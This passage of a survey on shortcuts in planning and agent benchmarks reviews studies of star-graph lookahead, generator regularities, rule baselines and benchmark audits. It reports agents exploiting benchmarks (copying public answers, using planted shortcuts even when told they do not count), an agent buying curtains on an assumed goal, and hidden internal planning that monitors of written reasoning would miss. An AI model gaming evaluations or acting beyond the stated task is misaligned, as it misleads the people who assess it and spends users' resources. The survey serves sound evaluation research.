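Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed training on the next token (here, a node) and suspected that more complex planning tasks would suffer from the same problem. Frydenlund (2025) disputes this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, which shows that small changes within standard training are enough to avoid the problem. One is to hide or replace some of the earlier nodes at random. If 9 is hidden, the model must predict 4 without looking up the edge leaving 9, but it can trace back one step from 16. Predicting the first node takes one more step of the same kind, so predicting 4 lets the model practise on an easier part of the problem.

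Frydenlund argues that this practice matters more than blocking the cheat. Models could also learn the task when the list gave each arm's edges in order from the start outwards, mixed with other arms' edges. The cheat works just as well on such a list, so it can't be the only cause of the failure. But the graphs had at most five arms, and the remedies worked less reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous.

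Other remedies make the model predict more than the next node. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. On the largest graphs it tested, which had five arms, only this method reached perfect accuracy, and models with extra outputs for predicting several nodes ahead failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state. This method solved every size of star graph tested, while three methods based on predicting several tokens did not.

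Failure on star graphs depends on the combination of this task and a particular way of training, so it is weak evidence that language models in general cannot look ahead.

### How far models can look ahead without writing anything down

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the forced part of the answer by asking only for the first node. They wanted to know how many steps a model can plan internally, because people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning would miss that planning.

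Star graphs suit this purpose because they offer few cues that a simple rule could use. All the arms have the same length, and the researchers shuffled the edges and the node numbers, so neither an arm's length nor its place in the list shows which arm is right. The number of nodes on each arm, called the depth, sets the number of steps needed to trace it. Xu and colleagues left out graphs with a depth of two, where a model can return the node next to the target. They also trained each model at only one depth, so it could not build up a method from easier graphs.

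The researchers tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. They counted a model as reaching a given depth if it was detectably better than chance for at least one of these arm counts, which is a generous standard.

| Model | Training or prompting | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
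| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Prompted without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Prompted with examples | 7 |

GPT-4o managed only two more steps than a tiny transformer, but the comparison is uneven because the transformer trained on 100,000 graphs and GPT-4o on 100. Luck may also affect whether a model learns the method in a given training run. Qwen 3 32B solved graphs of depth five almost perfectly with four or five arms, but it was no better than chance with two, three or ten. It is unclear why two arms should be harder than four.

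The fine-tuned models could apply the method to deeper graphs than those on which they could discover it. None learned anything useful when trained at a depth of six, but some trained at five beat chance at depths of up to eight. When they failed on deeper graphs, they often named a node further along the correct arm, as if they had traced back from the target and stopped too early. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of shallow and deep graphs.

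Writing out the steps removed most of the difficulty. Models that learned to trace the arm back in writing solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. The ceilings in the table are therefore weak evidence about models that can reason at length before answering, but they are relevant to benchmarks that allow only a final plan.

These findings also help explain why Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed on two-arm graphs in 2024. Those graphs had a depth of four, one more than Xu and colleagues' small transformer could manage. Asking only for the first node makes the cheat impossible, but, like the cheat, it prevents the model from using the later nodes as practice. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise found the first node particularly hard to learn in isolation.

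### New maps and longer routes

A star graph involves one real decision, whereas most route planning involves many. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. They first trained it on 10 million random walks across all the maps, which taught it which places were connected but not how to find a short route. They then trained it on shortest routes of up to 20 steps, all on one map of 2,000 places.

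On other maps, the model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. These maps shared no places with the training map, so the model could not have been repeating memorised routes. It seems to have learned a general rule, such as stepping to a neighbouring place that is closer to the target. Tong and colleagues found support for this by training a small network to estimate the remaining distance from the model's internal activity. On a new map, the small network chose the correct one of ten distance ranges up to 86% of the time.

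The model did much worse on longer routes. Some decline is expected because a longer route has more places to go wrong. To separate this effect from a failure of the rule, the researchers split each long route into two parts within the trained length and asked the model for each part separately.

| Result | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Found a shortest route | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Solved both parts separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
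| Found a shortest route when it could solve both parts | 81.1% | 58.9% |

Most of the decline occurs because the model cannot keep applying the rule, a failure Tong and colleagues call recursive instability. Among the longest routes in the table, the model failed on 41% of those whose parts it could solve. It would have solved nearly all of these if difficult stretches were the only problem.

These scores give credit only for the shortest routes, so they are stricter than a validity score. Accepting any legal route to the target raised the scores but did not stop the decline. In a sample of failures on routes of 40 to 50 steps, 45% were valid but too long, 49% never reached the target and 6% contained an illegal move.

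The model's rule works on new maps but depends on the range of route lengths in the training data. The model may have learned to judge distances only within that range, although the study doesn't test this explanation. Adding a few routes of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised the score on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even in much larger numbers, and routes of 80 steps made the score worse. Adding the 32- and 34-step routes put 30-step routes inside the training range, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had learned to go beyond that range. Reinforcement learning never beat the best ordinary training. Picking the shortest of ten attempts raised scores, but they still fell as the routes got longer.

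### Tests from the same generator

If Tong and colleagues had tested only routes of up to 20 steps, the model would have looked almost perfect. Many evaluations have this weakness because their test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks. As with the pictures of stars and moons, new examples that share the training examples' regularities can't reveal that a model relies on them. Removing duplicates doesn't fix this, and enlarging the test set only makes the misleading score more precise.

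Frydenlund describes a shortcut in an earlier version of the star-graph task. The generator kept each arm's edges together and in order, and shuffled only the arms. The first node of the correct arm was therefore always the same number of positions before the target in the list. A model could find that node by counting back from the target, without tracing any edges, and would be right on every new graph from that generator. The shortcut no longer works if the edges are shuffled individually.

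The Clever Hans cheat fails even on graphs from the training generator because it relies on seeing the correct earlier nodes, which the model is given only during training. The counting rule relies on how the generator writes the list, so it keeps working until someone changes the generator.

Huang and colleagues (2024) criticised testing models on tasks generated with the same settings as their training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on several planning domains. On new tasks with the same settings, its validity score was between 98.5% and 100%, depending on the domain. The score fell to 13.5% on Blocksworld tasks that needed longer plans, and to zero on unfamiliar domains and obfuscated versions of familiar ones.

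In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40,000 tasks from ten domains. Its validity score was 82.9% on new tasks from those domains but zero on 500 tasks from two others. Removing timestamps and brackets from the training plans lowered the score considerably, although the actions were the same. They conclude that the model relied heavily on patterns specific to each domain.

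A model could learn the table rule for Blocksworld and still score zero on an unfamiliar domain, so that zero doesn't show that the original score came from a shortcut. The 13.5% on longer Blocksworld plans is more informative. The table rule works at any length, so a model that followed it would fail only through occasional slips. If slips were equally likely at every step, plans would have to be about 130 times as long for the score to fall from 98.5% to 13.5%, so slips at a constant rate are an unlikely explanation.

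A small model can learn the table rule reliably. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained one on the individual steps of the rule and stored its intermediate results in an external memory. It solved more than 99% of new Blocksworld tasks, but the training had included tasks with the same numbers of blocks, so the score doesn't show whether the model could handle more blocks. For the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the researchers held back some instructions from training. Success averaged 92%, and the main source of errors was arithmetic with numbers the model had not seen. A test using only familiar numbers would not have revealed this weakness.

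## Checking a benchmark for shortcuts before running a model

The counting rule for star graphs worked because of how the generator wrote its lists, and anyone who read the generator's code could have found it. Many other shortcuts can also be detected without training a model. A designer can look for them by running simple rules, hiding part of each task, checking what the generator varies, and working out how hard the tasks are to compute.

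### Simple rules as baselines

A rule baseline is the validity score of a simple hand-written rule on the same tasks as the models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Read the generator's code and a sample of tasks, and note what the tasks have in common.
2. Write a rule that uses each regularity, without any search or backtracking.
3. Run the rules on the models' tasks and pass the plans through the same checker.
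4. Report the scores beside the models' scores, separately for each type and size of task.
5. Remove the regularity, leave the logic of the task unchanged, and run the rules again.

The last step separates shortcuts from methods that solve the whole domain. Region grouping lost almost all its score when the regions disappeared, but the table rule would still solve any new set of Blocksworld towers.

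Four rules are a good starting point for most planning benchmarks, because each ignores a different part of the task.

| Rule | What it ignores | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Everything except the items to include | Valid plans are common enough to guess |
| Nearest or cheapest next | The effect of a choice on later ones | Early choices rarely block later ones |
| Group by category | The individual links between items | Categories predict which links exist |
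| Commonest answer | The whole task | One answer is correct too often |

Comparing a model's score with a simple rule's can mislead. In BANGLAPLAN, always answering "infeasible" scores 25.6%, while Gemma 3 scores only 8.5%. However, Masud and colleagues found that 70.3% of Gemma 3's answers broke the required format, which a fixed answer never does. Subtracting the rule's score from the model's can also mislead, because a model that barely beats the rule, as Qwen3.5-27B did with its reasoning off, may still have got many of its points from correct plans. Masud and colleagues avoid both problems by reporting correct plans, false "infeasible" answers and format errors separately.

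Scoring each type of task separately can show where a simple rule is enough. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tested models on 955 requests to a ticket machine in six metro systems. The models could call tools, including a route planner and a fare calculator, and fourteen automatic checks gave points for results such as the correct route and fare. The best model scored 93.6 out of 100 on these checks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.0, but a script that only chained the tools together scored 84.6. The script came within a few points of the models on routes and fares. The models did better mainly on requests that involved changed policies, accessibility, timing or several complications at once. A high routing score here is little evidence that a model can plan a route, because the route planner finds the route.

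### Hiding part of the task

A rule baseline requires someone to think of the rule, so an alternative is to train a small model on only part of the input, which is called a partial-input baseline. The steps, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, are to choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it. If the model does much better than guessing, some of the answers can be predicted from that part alone.

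Two papers from 2018 used this method on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) hid the first sentence from their model in ten datasets, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, the model clearly beat the rule of always giving the most common answer. On the SNLI dataset, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for the rule.

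Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the problem to the habits of the paid workers who wrote a second sentence for each type of answer. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for them. Words such as "no" and "nobody" therefore became signs of a contradiction. A leading model of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test and 72.7% on the examples that the researchers' own model got wrong without the first sentence.

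The designer of a planning benchmark can run a similar test by hiding the starting state, the goal or a constraint, having a rule or a small model write a plan, and checking that plan against the full task. The plan "load, drive, unload" would pass all hundred of the imaginary delivery tasks with the starting state hidden. In the nine-city task, a solver without the flight list can still reach 25% by grouping the cities.

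That 25% also shows how a partial-input baseline can understate a problem, since the rule that scores 98% needs both the city names and part of the flight list. Feng and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case by adding a code word to both sentences of each example in a language dataset. The two words revealed the answer only in combination, so a model given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding either. They found a milder version in the real SNLI data, where adding the last noun of the withheld sentence raised a model's score from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a single noun would be useless to a person.

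A model can also succeed without the full task for harmless reasons. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, has models answer from the choices alone and then guess the missing question. If the guess matches the real question, the model has in effect answered the question as intended, so the toolkit does not report a shortcut. Planning tests that use a large pretrained model need a similar precaution. A model that can state the hidden dates of a trip in NATURAL PLAN has probably memorised the task, which is a different fault from using a shortcut.

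*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to LIBERO, a popular benchmark in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. The researchers trained a small model that received camera images and a task number but never saw the instruction. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on the benchmark's four suites, within one percentage point of the best published result on three of them. The researchers used the test itself to pick the best of several saved versions of the model, but the average without this selection was still 95.1%.

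The small model did much worse on two other benchmarks. It scored 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best result was 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79.2%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that these benchmarks lack a shortcut, but Feng and colleagues' argument supports only the narrower conclusion that this model did not find one.

### Comparing what a generator should vary with what it does

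A benchmark's tasks can vary less than its generator's settings suggest. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a Blocksworld test with 7 to 20 blocks whose plans have at most 10 steps. Moving a block takes two steps, one to lift it and one to put it down, so no plan can move more than five blocks. The solutions to the larger tasks are therefore much like those to the smaller ones, even though the larger tasks look harder. Katz and colleagues also warn that generators can produce tasks that differ only in their names. Counting the tasks that remain distinct after renaming would reveal these duplicates.

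This audit can be precise for robot benchmarks because positions are easy to measure. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, by Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, examined the starting positions in LIBERO. In each of the ten tasks in the LIBERO-Object suite, the robot must put a different grocery item in a basket. The task files allow the item to start anywhere in a 5 cm by 5 cm square. But in the 50 starting states supplied for each task, its positions span at most 1.9 cm, and in six tasks it always starts at the same point. The other three suites use the full regions specified in their files.

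The researchers measure this with the placement radius, the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's starting positions:

R = min over c of (max over s of ‖x(s) − c‖)

Here x(s) is the object's position in starting state s, and c is any point on the table. The best c is the centre of the circle. A robot that always aimed there would never be off by more than R, even if its only input were the task number.

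Suppose an object has three possible starting positions, each 2 cm from the other two. The smallest circle around them has a radius of 2/√3, or about 1.15 cm. A gripper that tolerates an error of 1.2 cm could pick up the object every time by aiming at the circle's center, without detecting the object's position. Comparing that tolerance with the largest distance between two positions, 2 cm, would wrongly suggest that it couldn't.

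The table combines the average placement radius of the target objects with the scores of the small model that Jiang and colleagues trained without instructions.

| LIBERO suite | Average placement radius | Score without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.30 cm | 100.0% |
| Goal | 1.48 cm | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 2.15 cm | 99.0% |
| Long | 3.10 cm | 92.4% |

Fixed object positions can't fully explain these scores, because the model did almost as well on the Goal and Spatial suites, where the objects move more. The model had camera images and may have seen where the objects were. Allada and colleagues likewise describe fixed positions as one possible shortcut among others.

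To test whether the fixed positions matter in practice, they used one task, picking up a can of alphabet soup. They drew new starting positions for the can from the full 5 cm square and changed nothing else. The same hand-programmed controller moved the arm throughout, but it received the target's position in three ways.

| Source of the target's position | Successes, supplied states | Successes, redrawn states |
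|---|---|---|
| Looked up from the task number | 25 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Predicted by a trained model | 19 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| True position, read at the start | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |

The lookup succeeded on 25 of the 30 supplied states without using images or the instruction. Its five failures may be due to the basket, which still moved slightly between states. On the redrawn states, it lost 17 of its successes and gained 2, a change very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007). Some successes are to be expected on the redrawn states, since about half of the square lies within 2 cm of the centre.

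The controller succeeded on all 30 redrawn states when it had the true position (last row), so the states were not too hard for it. The trained model's drop from 19 to 13 is small enough to be chance, but unfamiliar positions could also have caused it.

Allada and colleagues caution that their experiment covers one task and one controller, with only 30 trials per main condition, and that they created the new states themselves. The experiment does not show that any trained robot model uses the shortcut. Predicting success from the placement radius also requires knowing how large an error the robot can tolerate. The researchers tried to measure this tolerance by shifting the aim on two tasks. On one, successes fell from 10 out of 10 to 9 with a 1 cm shift, 5 with 2 cm and none with 4 cm. But each trial tested only one direction from one starting state, so the results do not establish a safe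 distance.

Jiang and colleagues tested trained models on new starting states. On CALVIN, another robot benchmark, the official test always starts the blocks in the same places. When the researchers varied these places within the range used in training, the best of three models completed an average of 3.14 out of five tasks in a row, down from 4.17. On LIBERO, redrawing the starting states with the same generator changed three models' scores by less than one percentage point. This small change would be reassuring if the new states covered the full declared regions, but a generator that had fixed the targets in place would do so again.

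### How hard the tasks are to compute

A benchmark can vary everything it claims to and still be solvable by a simple rule, as Blocksworld is. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, can sometimes reveal this in advance. Katz and colleagues urge researchers to use it before drawing conclusions about language models. Planning in general is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and probably much harder. But individual domains can be far easier, and results from them may be weak evidence about planning as a whole.

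The difficulty also depends on whether the benchmark requires the best plan or accepts any valid one. A common mistake is to compare a model that only has to find a valid plan with A*, a search method often used to find the best one. Most of A*'s computation goes to proving that no better plan exists, so the model can look impressive for skipping work the task doesn't require.

A planner's running time can't replace this analysis, because a problem that takes a planner a long time may still have a simple solution. The International Planning Competition once included an easy domain called Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The many equivalent orders for carrying the balls overwhelm some search programs, but a person would just move them one after another.

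Complexity results usually describe the hardest tasks in a domain, while a generator may produce only easy ones. Finding a route through every city once is NP-hard in general, yet region grouping solves nearly all the nine-city tasks. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (Howe and Dahlman, 2002) cites a study which found that the best-known Blocksworld problems are unusual because they need only short plans and their shortest solutions are easy to find. A proof that a domain is easy therefore reveals a weakness in the benchmark, but the tasks themselves still need checking if the domain is proven hard.

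A slide by Katz and colleagues for ICML, a major machine learning conference, summarizes their advice in a checklist. The checklist is for planning research in general, but each item can also help uncover an undeserved score.

| Checklist item | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Define the problem and its assumptions | Separates the task's own rules from habits of the generator |
| State guarantees and, if possible, complexity | Shows whether a rule can solve every task without search |
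| Use strong baselines with matching guarantees | Prevents flattering comparisons |
| Check plans with an independent, sound validator | Catches plans that break the rules |
| Report time, memory, model calls, retries and tools | Exposes success through repeated guessing |
| Vary the domains, difficulty and tasks | Reveals dependence on one generator or on memorised answers |

Retries can make random guessing much more likely to succeed. If 2.3% of the possible orders in a nine-city task are valid, 100 random guesses will include a valid one about 90% of the time. The checklist's main gap is that it asks for strong baselines but doesn't mention weak ones. Weak baselines, such as a crude rule, are useful for showing how little is needed to solve the tasks, whereas a strong planner shows how well they can be solved.

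### Rules that nobody tried

Finding a shortcut in a benchmark does not show that a model uses it. Showing that it does requires evidence from the model's behaviour, such as a record of its actions.

A clean result is limited too, because it covers only the rules and missing parts that someone thought to test. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way a model might cheat. Automating the search for simple methods could test more of them. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had Claude Opus 5 write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers that introduced new deep learning models. They measured how much of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published model each baseline closed. If the trivial predictor scores 50 and the published model 90, a baseline that scores 88 closes 95% of the gap. The median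 was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the typical baseline matched or beat the published model.

Some of these baselines were not simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural network library. The scripts only had to be reasonable baselines that stayed within limits on computing time and used no pretrained models. A version for planning would also have to forbid search. Otherwise, a script could get a near-perfect score by trying every order of the nine cities until one worked, which would not show whether the benchmark has shortcuts.

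## Checking whether a model used a shortcut

The cheapest place to look for signs that a model used a shortcut is in the scores that researchers already have.

### Splitting the score

The first step is to separate the tasks that the rule solves from those on which it fails. If the rule solves a share h of the tasks, and the model scores a on those tasks and b on the rest, its overall validity score is

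S = h × a + (1 − h) × b

If the rule solves 80% of the tasks, and the model scores 95% on those and 25% on the others, its overall score is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25%, or 81%. A model that scored 81% on both groups would have the same total, though it would be far better at the tasks the rule can't solve. The total also depends on the task generator. If the rule solved only half the generated tasks, the first model would score 60% overall, even with the same accuracy on each group.

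Small benchmarks make the split unreliable. With 100 tasks, only 20 fall in the second group, so a score of 25% there means five successes. The model's true score on such tasks could plausibly be between about 11% and 47%.

Even a gap too large to be chance doesn't prove that the model used the rule, because the tasks the rule solves may be easier. The table shows an invented benchmark of 2,000 tasks in which difficulty explains the whole gap.

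| Type of task | Rule works | Rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short plans, few choices | 1,500 tasks, model scores 100% | 25 tasks, model scores 100% |
| Long plans, many choices | 100 tasks, model scores 20% | 375 tasks, model scores 20% |
| All tasks | 95% | 25% |

This model solves every short task and a fifth of the long ones, whether or not the rule works. Its scores on tasks that the rule solves and tasks that it doesn't differ by 70 points only because most of the tasks that the rule solves are short. Differences in difficulty can also affect published split scores. *BenchMarker* reports that models score higher on multiple-choice questions that also appear online. Memorisation would explain this, but easy questions may also circulate more widely.

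The remedy is to compare tasks that match on plan length and number of choices. A choice is a step where the rules allow several actions and some of them lead away from the goal. Tasks need to match on both because a path along a star graph can be 20 steps long and contain only one choice. If the model had relied on the rule, its scores would still differ within each row of the table.

Matching on measured features can miss other sources of difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) instead rates the difficulty of each multiple-choice question by the share of the other models that answer it correctly, and counts a question as easy if that share is above 75%. But if the other models use the same shortcut, the tasks it solves will all count as easy, and matching on this rating will hide the shortcut's effect.

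Using pairs of nearly identical tasks avoids much of this trouble. *SenseMath* (2026) pairs each mathematics problem that has a numerical shortcut with a control version that has the same template and scale but blocks the shortcut.

### Changing the input

Researchers can also change a task, for example by obfuscating it or removing information that the intended reasoning needs, and compare the model's answers before and after. If the model still answers correctly without the needed information, it may have used a shortcut. In *DSGym* (2026), a framework for testing data-science agents, one question asks whether the variable "smoke" in a data file is numerical or categorical. An agent without access to the file correctly guessed "categorical" from the variable's name.

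In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 situations from the middle of recorded runs in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, current observation and available actions unchanged. Five models each responded ten times to every situation. They were instructed to give some analysis, followed by either an action or a question for the user.

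| Model | Acted in ALFWorld | Acted in ScienceWorld | Acted in WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the remaining responses asked what the task was. The models generally acted more often when the situation suggested a next step, such as when an agent had picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe. In ALFWorld situations of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a place or a procedure.

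Acting without a task isn't always a mistake, since some actions would help with almost any goal, and the history can suggest what the missing goal is. The actions on WebShop are harder to justify. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 of its 1,000 responses there, and in 920 of those 960 it wrote that the requirements were missing. Liu and colleagues used a separate model as a judge, and it classified all 920 actions as depending on those requirements. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the goal was not stated, assumed that the user wanted grey curtains because it had just selected grey, and bought them.

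The placeholder experiment shows that a model can continue without a task, but not that it ignores a task it is given. A second experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers fine-tuned models on recorded runs, then showed them a recorded situation with a new task that made the recorded action wrong. If the original task called for a blue product and the new one asks for red, a model that still selects blue is following the context rather than the task. In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as fine-tuning progressed. A planning benchmark could use the same test by keeping the cities and flights, changing the required dates, and counting how often the model returns the old route.

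### Removing an input can mislead

A model can use a piece of information even if its behaviour stays the same without it, as Li, Ning and Kong (2026) show in *The Default Trap*. They gave agents customer-service and office tasks in which two records, A and B, were both worth reading and the order didn't matter. Some runs included written guidance to read A first, others had guidance to read B first, and a third set had none.

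On 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the guidance closely. It read A first in 90.9% of runs when the guidance favoured A, but in only 0.3% when the guidance favoured B. Removing the guidance that favoured A would not have shown this, because the model usually read A first anyway. It did so in 84.9% of runs without guidance, a drop of only 6 points.

Li and colleagues then asked where that default came from. In 20 retail and 20 airline tasks, A was the first record in a customer's list of orders or reservations and B was the last. They reversed the list and changed nothing else. They ran three models on each task three times under each combination of list order and guidance, for 2,160 runs. Each run stopped once the agent had read one of the records or otherwise finished. The table shows how much less often agents without guidance chose A after the reversal.

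| Model | Retail tasks | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 points | 80.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.3 points | 63.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.7 points | 98.3 points |

Without guidance, the agents mostly chose whichever record came first. Switching the guidance from B to A raised the share of runs that chose A by 96.7 to 100 percentage points, regardless of the order of the list.

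Choosing the first record did no harm in these tasks, so it wasn't a shortcut. It would become one in a benchmark whose generator tended to list the right choice first, much as the old star-graph generator revealed the answer by its position. Shuffling the list would show whether a model relies on that order. In the nine-city task, the results suggest that replacing the flight list with one containing different flights is a better test of whether a model reads it than deleting it. Without the list, a model that groups cities by region might return the same route even if it normally checks every leg.

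A large change in one choice may have little effect on the final score. In 1,080 runs that continued to the end of the task, the guidance changed the success rate by −19.4 to +8.3 points compared with no guidance. None of the changes on retail and airline tasks was clearly different from zero. To find out how much a shortcut inflates a validity score, researchers have to measure the score as well as the choice.

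### Tracing the shortcut through a run

Agents that use tools leave records of the files they opened, the searches they ran and the work they submitted. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such records in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* to look for cases where an agent earned points without the ability the benchmark was supposed to test. They call anything that makes this possible an exposure and sort exposures by where they enter the evaluation.

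| Source of exposure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | The solution is public | The agent copies a bug fix from the project's public history |
| Hidden state | The agent can read withheld information | Hidden tests are in a readable folder |
| Generation mechanism | The generator follows a predictable pattern | The order of the variables gives away cause and effect |
| Interaction feedback | Responses from the evaluator reveal the target | The agent infers the answer from repeated scores |
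| Evaluation pipeline | The scoring program gives credit wrongly | An empty submission gets full marks |

Of these, the generation mechanism is the closest to a shortcut in a planning benchmark. In one case, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which, but the generator always listed causes before their effects. Considering only earlier variables as possible causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The researchers built this case to test their approach, so it shows how large the effect can be but not how often it happens.

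The auditing method HackDetect checks whether the benchmark exposed something, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. It starts from the benchmark's rules, the record of the run, the submitted work and the grader's output. A filter first picks out events that may matter, such as reading a private file. A language model then examines each event. The model can open the saved files but can't run anything or change the score. Its verdict must cite specific events, files or lines, and a further check rejects citations that don't match the records.

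The method confirms a case only if the agent used a shortcut and received credit for the result. This excludes an agent that opens a file of hidden answers but doesn't use them, and one that copies answers but receives no credit. In one confirmed case, the task was to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input. The best-known design, with 60 comparisons, was public. The agent's record contained no search for a design, its submission reproduced the public one, and the grader gave it full marks.

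When a comparable score without the exposure exists, the researchers subtract it from the score that the agent received:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

For the causal task, G = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621. The five cases with a usable comparison had gaps between 0.447 and 1.00. The smallest gap, from a benchmark called Frontier Science, is less reliable than the others. It equals the difference between the average score of runs that closely followed a published paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). Runs that found the paper may also have differed in other ways, a problem that affects split scores too.

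### Why the audit's rates are not prevalence estimates

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share with a confirmed problem ranged from zero in five of the groups they audited to 67.0% in Frontier Science. These figures describe only the audited runs, not the benchmarks as a whole.

In five of the groups, the researchers audited only runs that looked suspicious. Suppose they audit the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 runs and confirm 20 cases. The rate among the audited runs is 20%, but if the other 900 are clean, the true rate is 2%. The Frontier Science figure instead covers only the 494 of 960 runs that passed. Its 331 confirmed cases make up 67% of the passing runs but 34% of all runs.

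Errors in the audit add to the uncertainty. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, HackDetect found 29 of the 38 that had copied from a source and wrongly flagged two others. Its precision (the share of flagged runs that had copied) was therefore 0.94, and its recall (the share of copying runs that it flagged) was 0.76. The audits also used different judge settings for different batches of runs, so even the ranking of the benchmarks is uncertain.

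### Planting a shortcut on purpose

An auditor who plants the shortcut knows in advance what to look for. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks in which an agent writes a program to predict values in a table. The agent can repeatedly check its program's score on a public test set that contains the shortcut. A hidden test set lacks it, so a program that relies on the shortcut scores well on the public set and badly on the hidden one.

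In the first task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is the sum of a part that depends on the row's other features, an offset specific to the entity, and noise. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can estimate an entity's offset from its earlier values. The hidden test has new entities with no earlier values. In the second task, the public test contains near-copies of training rows with exactly the same values. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so the only way to stay above 50% is to fit the program to the public test's particular labels.

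Seven agents attempted the tasks at three data sizes, ten times each, with and without an extra instruction. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all of which now have successors. Two language models reviewed each run's records and its scores on both test sets. They judged that 57.1% of the submitted programs used a shortcut on average, with rates of 82.5% for repeated entities, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips.

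The hidden test results agree with these judgements but don't independently confirm them, because the judges had seen the hidden scores. In the first two tasks, the programs that the judges flagged had a median error about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with a difference of about 0.01 for the other programs.

The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among runs with at least one, its rate was 46.8%.

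Under the extra instruction, an improvement didn't count if it relied on leaked information, duplicates, repeated entities or similar features of the benchmark. The instruction reduced shortcut use from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose shortcut use fell by 24.4 points. Shortcut use fell by 8.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the change was not clearly different from zero for any of the other five models. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid made no clear difference.

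The rate without the added instruction is best read as showing which method the agents chose. Their original instructions were to get the lowest possible error without using the test labels directly, with no mention that a later test would contain new entities. Predicting from a user's past values is sensible when the same users will return. The added instruction made the intended claim explicit, so the 54.0% is better evidence that agents use a shortcut even when they have been told it doesn't count.

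### What written reasoning can show

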